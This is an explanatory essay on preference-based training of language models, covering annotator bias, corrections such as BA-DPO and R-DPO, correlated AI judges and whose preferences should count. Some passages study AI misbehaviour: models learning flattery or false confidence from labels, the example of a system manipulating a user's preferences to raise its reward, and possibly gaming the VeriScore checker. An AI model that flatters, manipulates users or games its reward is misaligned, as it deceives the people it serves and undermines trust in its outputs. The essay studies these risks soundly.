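The table shows how much of DPO's shift each method removed in the experiments with planted name biases and with real annotators' preference for length. Zero means no improvement on DPO, and 100% means a return to the reference policy's rate. A negative figure means the shift grew. Where there are two figures, they are for the 0.5-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. Single figures are for the smaller model.

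| Method | Woman-coded names | Black-coded names | Added length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-DPO, one bias for everyone | 89%, 95% | 81%, 93% | 45%, 50% |
| BA-DPO, shared bias plus deviations | 91%, 95% | 83%, 93% | 51%, 46% |
| R-DPO | −1% | at most 5% | 77%, 89% |
| SamPO | 5% | 2% | −38%, −7% |
| Group-DRO | 8%, 4% | 11%, 18% | −6%, −5% |
| EM-DPO | 9% | 61% | not tested |

BA-DPO removed most of the name bias without lowering the quality scores that a separate reward model gave to the answers. Adding individual deviations made almost no difference to the trained model, as the theory predicts. The deviations did describe the annotators well, and the estimated biases correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for gender-coded names and 0.98 for race-coded names. But a correlation doesn't change if every estimate is wrong by the same amount, so these figures confirm only that the votes reveal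 how annotators differ from one another.

Group-DRO handles disagreement by giving more weight to whichever group of annotators the model currently predicts worst, which does little about a bias that every group shares. EM-DPO looks for hidden types of annotator, but it put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into one type. Its 61% for black-coded names came from mixing in a policy with the opposite bias, and it varied widely between runs (± 33 points). Ferrara and colleagues had to write their own versions of both methods, so the original developers might have got better results.

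R-DPO and SamPO both correct for length. SamPO samples tokens from the longer response so that both responses contribute the same number to the implicit reward. In these tests, training with SamPO produced longer answers than training with DPO. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces R-DPO, which adds α times the difference in length to the reward gap inside the loss. This is like BA-DPO with a bias of α per token that the developer sets by hand.

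At the published setting of α = 0.02, R-DPO treats a 200-token difference in length as a bias of 4 in log-odds, enough for the longer response to win 98% of votes. The MultiPref annotators chose the markedly longer response only 73% of the time. R-DPO therefore overcorrected, and answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the reference policy's answers. Ferrara and colleagues used α = 0.005 for the table for this reason. Even at that setting, the model came to favour the shorter response in pairs that differed in length, so they conclude that R-DPO had reversed the bias.

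BA-DPO's figure of about half is harder to judge, because some of the extra length may have been useful. Ferrara and colleagues rely instead on the small model's extra reward accuracy when responses differed in length. BA-DPO cut this from 12.6 percentage points to 1.9 or less, which they take as a sign that the bias has gone. But a model that had correctly learned that longer answers were better would show the same extra accuracy, and BA-DPO would remove that too, so the result doesn't establish that the preference for length was a bias.

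The experiment with names avoids this difficulty only because the researchers planted the bias, so they knew the names had no value. If a developer declared "passes the test suite" as the attribute, BA-DPO would just as strongly discourage the model from learning to write correct code.

### When one correction strengthens another bias

BA-DPO works only on attributes that the developer declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared the gender coding of names but not the race coding, the probability of black-coded names stayed at 98.6%. BA-DPO also removed only 28% of the shift towards woman-coded names, compared with 89% when they declared both. Every name has both codings, and the model concentrated its signatures on black women's names, so the undeclared race bias also restored much of the gender bias. They ran this control only once.

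Penalising length had a similar effect. In the R-DPO run that shortened answers to 138 tokens, 70% of answers used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. The model used more formatting because it could no longer satisfy the annotators' preferences by writing longer answers.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this is a general risk. Attributes such as length, confidence and agreement with the user tend to occur together, and each partly indicates quality. If a developer penalises one, training can increase the others.

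They tested this with reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model and a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both shifts.

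It's less clear how the penalty did this. Hedges take extra words, so a model penalised for length may drop them and sound more confident. It may also leave out reasoning that would have helped it find the answer, in which case accuracy would fall whether or not the reward model favoured confident answers. Either way, correcting for length left the developer with a model that was more confident and wrong more often.

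Scores on a fixed set of test responses can't reveal such a problem, as Lamparth and colleagues prove. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, the same correction and the same test responses, but different reference policies. Every possible score on the test responses is identical across the four, even if the tester knows each response's true reward. Yet the trained models differ:

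- one improves, and no other bias changes
- one improves, but another bias changes as well
- one doesn't improve, and another bias changes
- one gets worse without any change in another bias

Developers have to examine what the trained model writes to tell these outcomes apart. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that had reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one benchmark. But for individual prompts, the correlation had become negative in four of the five reward models, and in three of them it was stronger than the original positive correlation.

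They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. Twelve showed that the trained model had improved, but not what had happened to its other biases. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports 10–40% shorter answers and better performance, but neither result shows whether the model became more confident or more agreeable.

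The proposed test doesn't solve the problem of the two worlds, because it requires a measure of whether the model's answers have truly improved and a list of attributes that shouldn't count as quality, and preference labels provide neither. Even a thorough test covers only the attributes on the list.

### Any values can explain any behaviour

The problem of the two worlds is a mild case of a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner contains all her mistakes and biases, and an observer sees only her actions.

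An annotator who always picks the commented function might value comments and pick what she values most, value plain code and pick what she values least, or value nothing and pick comments out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

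Watching a person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, doesn't rule out the explanation that the annotator acts out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the values and the planner. An observer can work out the behaviour from any full explanation in one short step, so no full explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The habit explanation is little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is nearly as simple as an explanation can be.

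An explanation that reverses a person's values fits her choices equally well. A programmer can turn a sensible account of what she wants and how she errs into the reversed one by putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner, which hardly lengthens the program. But a machine that used the reversed account to serve her would pursue whatever she most wanted to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They give only informal arguments for this conjecture. The case against relying on simplicity holds without the conjecture, because simplicity can't separate the sensible account from its reverse even if both are as short as possible.

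Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody would seriously believe annotators choose the answers they like least. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative and argue that observation alone can't supply them. The Bradley–Terry model includes one such assumption, that annotators choose the response with the higher reward more often than not, which rules out both habit and reversed values. BA-DPO relaxes this assumption with a single number per annotator, and that is enough to stop the votes from determining the answer. A sensible developer might believe in either of the worlds with comments, unlike the absurd explanations.

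### Assumptions about how people err

The mildest reply is to assume a little more about people's mistakes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn both a person's biases and her goals from her behaviour. They assume that she plans in the same way in similar tasks, but this isn't enough, because someone could consistently pursue the opposite of her goals. So they also assume either that her choices are close to the best ones or that the observer knows her goals in some of the tasks.

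In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether biases could be learned rather than assumed, using simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them planned inexactly, which reduced performance far more than the method improved it. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases. Better networks might reduce this loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for assumptions.

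For preference labels, assuming that people choose nearly as well as they could excludes reversed values, but it doesn't settle whether the comments are useful. An annotator with a bias of 1 chooses worse than an unbiased one, so the assumption favours the explanation that comments are useful. Ordinary DPO favours the same explanation, which would be wrong wherever annotators share a bias.

More specific assumptions about bias allow stronger conclusions about what a person prefers, but are also more likely to be wrong. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes will conclude that she wanted to finish on time. An observer who assumes that she overvalues immediate pleasure might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night.

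Knowing a person's bias can even help an observer infer her preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so her path doesn't show which reward she prefers. An optimist mistakenly takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference, but only to an observer who already knows she is an optimist.

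### A small set of trusted judgments

Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the common level from annotators who are known to be unbiased, though they leave this to future work. For these annotators θ is zero, so their votes on pairs that differ only in the attribute give its value, a. If trusted reviewers choose the commented function half the time, a is 0 and the other annotators' entire lean of 1 is bias. If they choose it 73% of the time, a is 1 and none of that lean is bias.

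A hundred independent judgments are enough to tell these two worlds apart, because the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points and the two rates are 23 points apart. Setting the model's behaviour takes more precision, because DPO amplifies small errors. A 50–50 result from 100 judgments leaves the value of comments uncertain by about 0.39 in either direction. If the reference policy uses comments half the time and β = 0.1, the optimal rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 98%. With 1,500 judgments, the range narrows to between 27% and 73%. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the practical range would be smaller. Comments may also be useful in a long function but clutter in a short one, in which case a single average would be wrong for both.

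The larger difficulty is deciding whom to trust, because developers can't identify an unbiased annotator from the votes, for the same reason that they can't work out the common level from them. An expert who disagrees with the crowd may be less biased or may have a different bias. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the researchers found far more factual errors than crowdworkers did, and their careful checking, rather than their disagreement with the crowd, justified relying on them. Developers would need a similar reason to trust their reviewers, such as knowing that they had more time or the source documents, or evidence that they judge accurately when the answer is known.

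Developers can sometimes keep an attribute from biasing annotators by hiding it. If they remove signatures before anyone votes, the names can't affect the labels. This wouldn't work for length. Ferrara and colleagues removed signatures and Markdown before scoring their models' answers, but found no way to hide length without changing the answer.

### Checks that don't depend on preferences

An outside check compares the annotators' choices with something other than a preference, such as a known answer or a program's test suite. Suppose a developer collects pairs of functions that pass all the same tests, but only one function in each pair has comments. If correctness is all that should count, both functions are equally good, and any preference for or against comments in the votes is bias. The developer could then measure that bias and enter it into BA-DPO as a fixed θ for pairs that no test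 covers.

This resembles Shah and colleagues' approach of learning someone's biases in tasks where her goals are known, and makes the same assumption, that people err in the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people use different rules of thumb in different domains. How much an annotator likes comments in short, testable functions may not match how much she likes them in a large program, and is weak evidence of how much she likes headings in medical advice.

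A weaker check is to show annotators two versions of a response that differ in only one attribute. Unlike an ordinary pair, such a pair rules out other differences between the responses as the cause of a preference. However, the votes still measure a + θ, so they show how strongly annotators favour comments but not whether annotators should favour them.

Splitting an attribute into useful and useless parts is harder still. Some of the extra length in a preferred answer may be needed explanation, and the rest padding. Lamparth and colleagues therefore treat an attribute as a whole, and note that finer divisions require interventions, verified labels or further assumptions. For instance, a developer could delete one paragraph at a time and test whether readers still solve the problem they asked about. For code, a test suite can do only some of this checking, because it shows whether comments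 affect what a function returns but not whether they help the next programmer change it.

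## Can any preference signal stand in for ground truth?

A test suite can show whether a function returns the right average, but no program can show whether a medical answer is cautious enough given what the patient left out. Doctors who thought it over might come to agree about the medical answer. Even after years of reflection, well-informed people disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat, and philosophers dispute whether the question has a correct answer.

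"Ground truth" therefore means something different for each of these tasks. For the function, it is a fact a program can check. For the medical answer, it is the judgement experts would settle on after reflection. For the question about meat, there may be no ground truth, and a label can then record only someone's opinion. Developers can get better labels than a hurried annotator's choice in several ways, and which ones help depends on the task.

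### More annotators, or better ones

Hiring more annotators is the simplest remedy, but it does little about errors that annotators share. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of ρ, then n annotators provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten annotators are worth 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under 5.

Better annotators can reduce shared errors, but experts don't always agree about what counts as a mistake. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) asked whether AI answers showed appropriate uncertainty when a question lacked important details. On a sample of 50 items, two independent clinicians agreed only moderately (Cohen's κ = 0.47). The low score is partly statistical, since κ tends to be low when most items belong in the same category.

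Annotators agree more often on narrow questions. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators examined how language models reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases about whether a particular step was present. Yet the quality of a model's reasoning had essentially no relation to whether its prediction matched the court's decision. A developer with careful labels of legal reasoning would still not know which answers had the right verdict.

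### More information and more time

Annotators could also judge under better conditions, for instance after reading the cited sources or hearing from someone who disagrees. Their labels would then be closer to informed preferences, which is a clear improvement for questions of fact.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more ambitious version, in which an AI system could try to infer what people would want if they knew more or had thought harder about what they value. The researchers consider this only a partial solution, because not every change of preference comes from learning something. A person can grow to love an art form by practising it, or come to want little because little was ever available. The later preferences in both cases are no better informed than the earlier ones.

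Suppose a user asks whether to take a well-paid job far from her ageing parents. Facts about salary and travel time help, but two people with all the facts could still choose differently, and so could the same person in different years. There may therefore be no single answer to what she would choose if fully informed.

Labels from a person's idealised self are also hard to collect. A developer can give annotators an extra hour, but not perfect knowledge and unlimited reflection. Any method that goes further has to predict what annotators would choose under those conditions, and nobody can check that prediction against an actual choice.

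### Language models as annotators

A language model can also make the comparisons, with the developer writing principles for it to apply to each pair of responses. Constitutional AI, an early method from Anthropic, also has the model criticise and revise its own answers using such principles, then trains it on the revisions. AI labels are cheap, and written principles are easier for anyone to examine and dispute than an annotator's habits.

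*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used AI labels to build a large Chinese preference dataset. GPT-4 scored both responses in each pair for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, once in each order. The response with the higher average became the preferred one. Models trained with DPO on this dataset usually scored higher than those trained on two older Chinese datasets, one of which used human labels. However, AI judges scored the models, and the datasets also differed in their prompts and size.

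To check the labels, the researchers had three PhD students and six language models judge the same 300 pairs.

| Who judged the pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two students | 77–80% |
| A student and a language model | 74–90% |
| Two language models | 90–96% |

Two of the students agreed more often with every language model than with either of the other students. Jin and colleagues conclude that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences.

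Other studies support this for some tasks. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used AI judges to score models' attempts at scientific discovery on three scales. The judges' agreement with the combined verdict of five experts (κ of 0.77 to 0.84) was within the range of agreement between individual experts. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that, in subjective domains, well-prompted AI judges match or exceed the level of agreement between people.

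However, the result depends on what the judge is looking for. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared average human and AI ratings of 300 samples of chatbot behaviour. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Deference is close to sycophancy, so the low correlation is a bad sign for using AI labels to remove sycophancy, although noise in the human ratings could also have lowered it.

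AI judges don't always agree with one another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict on repeated trials 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time.

### How judges can agree and still be wrong

Suppose two judges each pick the more accurate answer 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every pair but are still wrong on 25% of them.

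The language models in Jin and colleagues' test agreed with each other 93% of the time on average. Each model would have to be right about 96% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but their accuracy could be much lower if they made the same mistakes.

Comparing the models with people doesn't settle whether the models judge quality. Excluding ties, the figures fit a simple account in which students and models follow the same standard, the models more consistently. If everyone departed from that standard independently, students and models would agree on about 85% of pairs, and they agreed on 83%. But the standard could be either the quality of the answer or a shared preference for long, confident answers.

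Researchers need cases in which they trust the answer to separate accuracy from shared bias. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21. By the formula for correlated annotators, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two AI systems, one system seemed significantly better until the researchers accounted for the shared errors.

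Using stronger judges may not solve this. They make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make are more likely to be the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike between models that are individually accurate, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

The cause of the shared errors is uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. This could be because the judges had similar training, or because both tended to read instructions too literally or avoid giving top marks. Where the human raters disagreed among themselves, the labels may have been wrong rather than the judges.

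In the medical study, GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once, measured against human verdicts. The other three AI judges, from Anthropic, Google and xAI, also erred mostly towards leniency, so a majority vote among the four would not remove this bias. In DPO, equal leniency towards both responses would cancel out, as a change in annotators' strictness does, but leniency towards answers that sound too certain would not cancel out when the other response is properly cautious.

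The legal study found a similar problem. Its three AI judges agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did, but their scores did not agree with the humans' average, and the paper concludes that "reliability is not validity". Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. This helps where trusted answers exist, but for a contested moral question it is unclear who could supply them.

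### Preference pairs from a fact checker

A developer can also use an outside check to choose the preferred response. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) does this for long factual answers, where a model can easily mix correct and invented details. It uses VeriScore, in which language models split an answer into claims and compare each one with Google Search results. An answer's precision is the share of its claims that the search results support.

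The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 7,000 synthetic questions. For 3,000 of the questions, they had the model write ten answers to each and fine-tuned it on the most precise one. For the other 4,000, they also generated ten answers to each, but paired a more precise answer with a less precise one for DPO.

Leaving out a doubtful claim makes an answer both more precise and shorter, so the chosen response in each pair would tend to be the shorter one. DPO could then train the model to write much shorter answers instead of more accurate ones. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues kept only pairs in which the responses differed by no more than 10% in length and by more than 10 percentage points in precision. For each question, they then took the qualifying pair with the largest gap in precision, which left about 3,700 pairs.

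The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. It also includes versions trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method that generates several new answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4o judged how often each model's answers beat the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
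|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO raised precision by 11.9 points over SFT. Matching answer lengths seems to have worked, because the model also gave more supported facts than the original. At the SFT stage, the researchers had picked the most precise answers without controlling for length, and the number of supported facts fell by a quarter. Shorter answers probably explain at least part of that fall.

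But the DPO model won only 37.8% of comparisons with the original. Its pairs did not indicate whether a fact was relevant to the question, and the GRPO experiments suggest that this matters. In an early test, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then reciting correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers rewarded detail as well as precision, both scores rose but the win rate fell further.

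Rewarding relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%. The reward came from a language model that compared each new answer with one from the original model and picked the better one. The fact checker measured only part of what makes an answer good, so Chen and colleagues needed a preference judgement to cover the rest.

GRPO for precision alone won 43.5% of comparisons, so about two-thirds of the gap between DPO and the final GRPO model came from adding the relevance reward. The gap is therefore not mainly evidence against offline training. The study doesn't report how DPO would have performed with pairs also selected for relevance.

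No human checked the answers, partly because verifying one long response costs an estimated $4. VeriScore supplied the precision scores for both training and testing, although with different underlying models, so some of the improvement could come from learning what VeriScore accepts. It can also accept a false claim if a search result supports it. The preference pairs are closer to the truth than a reader's impression would be, but the checker can also be biased.

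### Where automatic checks have replaced labels

Reinforcement learning can use the result of a check directly, as a verifiable reward, without turning it into preference pairs. For example, a model earns a reward if its program passes the tests or its mathematics answer matches the known solution. Chen and colleagues describe online training of this kind as the standard way to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also appears throughout the 2026 training recipes that Lambert and Timbers survey.

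Verifiable rewards have replaced preference labels only for particular tasks. Chen and colleagues still describe human preferences as the usual training signal for general instruction following, normally through a reward model. Long factual answers fall between these cases because parts of them can be checked, but no method does this both efficiently and reliably.

Success on checkable tasks may not carry over to others. On the six sets of factual questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 10 points lower on precision than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. QwQ-32B scored 13 points lower than its counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that training focused on mathematics and code and neglected factual accuracy. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that verifiable rewards caused the drop.

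### What perfect labels would still leave out

Even unlimited, error-free preference labels can fail to make up for the lack of a ground-truth check. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, and their result holds even if the developer can ask for new labels during training.

Suppose a model can answer mathematics questions either directly or by repeatedly rechecking its work. On two easy questions, both methods reach the right answer, and the direct one is better by 0.1 because it is shorter. On a hard question, only rechecking gets the right answer, which is worth 1. The model can't tell in advance which questions are hard, so it has to use one method for all three.

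The direct method wins two of the three comparisons. But rechecking is better on average, by

(1 − 0.1 − 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.27 per question

A perfect label identifies the better answer but not how much better it is. Labels can therefore favour a model that does slightly better on most questions but much worse on a few, just as they can favour a majority of annotators who gain a little over a minority who lose a lot. This can happen even with a single annotator and no disagreement.

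Zhao and colleagues generalise this to any pretrained model and any method that learns only from preferences. They treat a pretrained model as a set of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for each prompt. If there are far more prompts than the model can tell apart, there is always some measure of quality on which the trained model falls far short of the best achievable model. It falls short by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

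Under the Bradley–Terry model, how evenly annotators split reveals the size of each reward gap. But Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can verify that annotators' errors follow this model, and that a slightly different one would hide the information. Suppose the chance of choosing y₁ is u₁ / (u₁ + u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the two responses' values. Values of 2 and 1 on one prompt then produce the same split as values of 200 and 100 on another, so the votes can't show which prompt matters more.

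They also tested whether annotators might penalise rechecking in practice. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they selected two correct responses, one of which backtracked to reconsider earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the response without backtracking in a large majority of cases. This held with both InstructGPT's labelling instructions and a one-line request to pick the better response.

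The experiment is only suggestive. The annotator was a language model, and the researchers did not train a model on its choices. Since both answers were correct, choosing the shorter response was reasonable. Such choices would do harm only if a model learned from them to stop rechecking on hard questions too. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how much ordinary training loses.

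A few ratings of how good responses are, or how much better one is than another, would largely solve the theoretical problem. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. In practice, the ratings would have to mean the same thing across prompts, and annotators don't use scales that consistently. For example, annotators have given the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100.

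### Are preferences the right target?

Better labels matter only if preferences are worth satisfying. The argument that they are assumes that people generally know their own interests best. On this view, their mistakes come from missing information or poor conditions for choosing, and careful elicitation can correct them. The remaining task is to combine different people's preferences fairly.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a way to combine them. Assume that each person's preferences are consistent enough to express as a utility function U, that the AI system's are too, and that everyone shares the same beliefs about what is likely to happen. Assume also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

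U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject several of these premises. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale, so a person may have no settled preference between a career abroad and a life near her parents. A utility function would have to rank them anyway. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

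Their next premise is that annotators comparing two chatbot responses are usually judging which is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful, often under the developer's guidelines, rather than reporting which one they want for themselves. An annotator's choice is therefore evidence about which response better meets a standard, and it can be wrong.

What people say they want can also differ from what they would approve of overall. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers might show what would please users, but not whether the model should write the stories, because the copyright holders have a claim too.

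Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role. For a general-purpose chatbot, these are the norms of a good assistant, who respects a person's values, admits uncertainty about them, and doesn't harm others on request. When a choice is hard because the options can't be compared, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best.

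A defender of preferences can answer that informed preferences already exclude most mistakes, and that people's preferences include concern for others. On this view, the copyright example shows only that the developer asked the wrong question. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the developer has to choose the right question before collecting any labels and so can't use the labels to choose it.

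An equally serious objection to norms is that somebody has to write them, and a committee's idea of a good assistant can be wrong, just as a majority's preferences can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the people affected should negotiate the norms, and that a fair procedure need not count every vote equally. For example, it might give copyright holders a veto, or rely on annotators from the groups most exposed to a harm, who often understand it best.

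This makes the choice of standard easier to challenge, which is an advantage over leaving it implicit in the labels, but it doesn't make the labels accurate. Annotators who apply a well-chosen norm of helpfulness can still favour the function with a comment on every line.

### Whose preferences, when preferences change?

Both the preference view and the norm view become harder to apply when a person's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She later asks for fast food and tells it to ignore her earlier instruction, so the assistant can't satisfy both her earlier and her later preferences.

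An AI system can also cause the change. In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He values the first one at −100 units of reward, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at 100. If the system aims to maximise Bob's satisfaction at each moment, converting him gives a higher total reward from the third step onwards.

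Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, each of which gives authority to different versions of a person. These five show the main difficulties:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The earlier self | Can hold people to preferences they have outgrown |
| The self at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| The final self | Ignores any objection people had before the system influenced them |
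| One "correct" self, such as a fully informed one | Someone has to decide which self is correct |
| Every self, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

If two versions of a person disagree about what the system should do, no behaviour is best for both. Any objective must then favour one of them or strike a compromise, and the preferences alone don't determine which. The researchers assume that the system knows every version's preferences perfectly, so better data wouldn't solve the problem.

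They think standard RLHF resembles serving the final self, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The same is true of most DPO labels. In offline training, the model can't influence the annotators who labelled its data, because they have already chosen. But it can still learn flattery or false confidence from labels that reward them, and later annotators may have spent years talking to models trained on such labels.

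Methods for handling preference drift involve the same choice, usually implicitly. Setting NS-DPO's discount factor, for example, means deciding how much weight an annotator's earlier judgement should have.

People manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of which self counts, and Carroll and colleagues agree that AI systems may be able to make acceptable trade-offs in the same way. Bob's case may seem artificially simple, but they offer their examples only to prove that each objective can fail. This is a convincing argument against hoping for a single correct formula, but it doesn't show how often these conflicts arise in ordinary use. If Alice asked for a function to average a list of numbers, for example, her earlier and later selves would want the same one.

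### When informed people still disagree

A test can show whether a function works, even if every annotator is wrong about it. Developers can at least try to get experts to agree on a medical question, and can treat lasting disagreement as a warning. When the question is whether it is wrong to eat meat, people disagree even about what it would mean for a label to be mistaken.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a label could be wrong even when every annotator agrees on it, and a developer would have no independent way to detect the error. Others hold that moral judgements express or depend on people's attitudes. On that view, labels could be wrong only in a weaker sense, for instance by differing from what annotators would endorse on reflection, and the developer would still have to decide whose attitudes count.

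DPO would amplify a 60:40 split among annotators over eating meat as it does any other majority preference, even if this dispute is never resolved. The trained model could then give users nearly the same verdict every time, although the annotators were divided.

A developer who adopts the ideal of a good assistant could instead ask annotators, for example, which response states the main arguments more accurately and leaves the decision to the user. People who disagree about eating meat may well agree on that, and specialists could check whether each argument's supporters would recognise it. The labels would then measure fairness and accuracy, which annotators can get right or wrong. Whether an assistant should stay neutral is a separate value judgement, and on some issues, such as slavery, few people would want it to.
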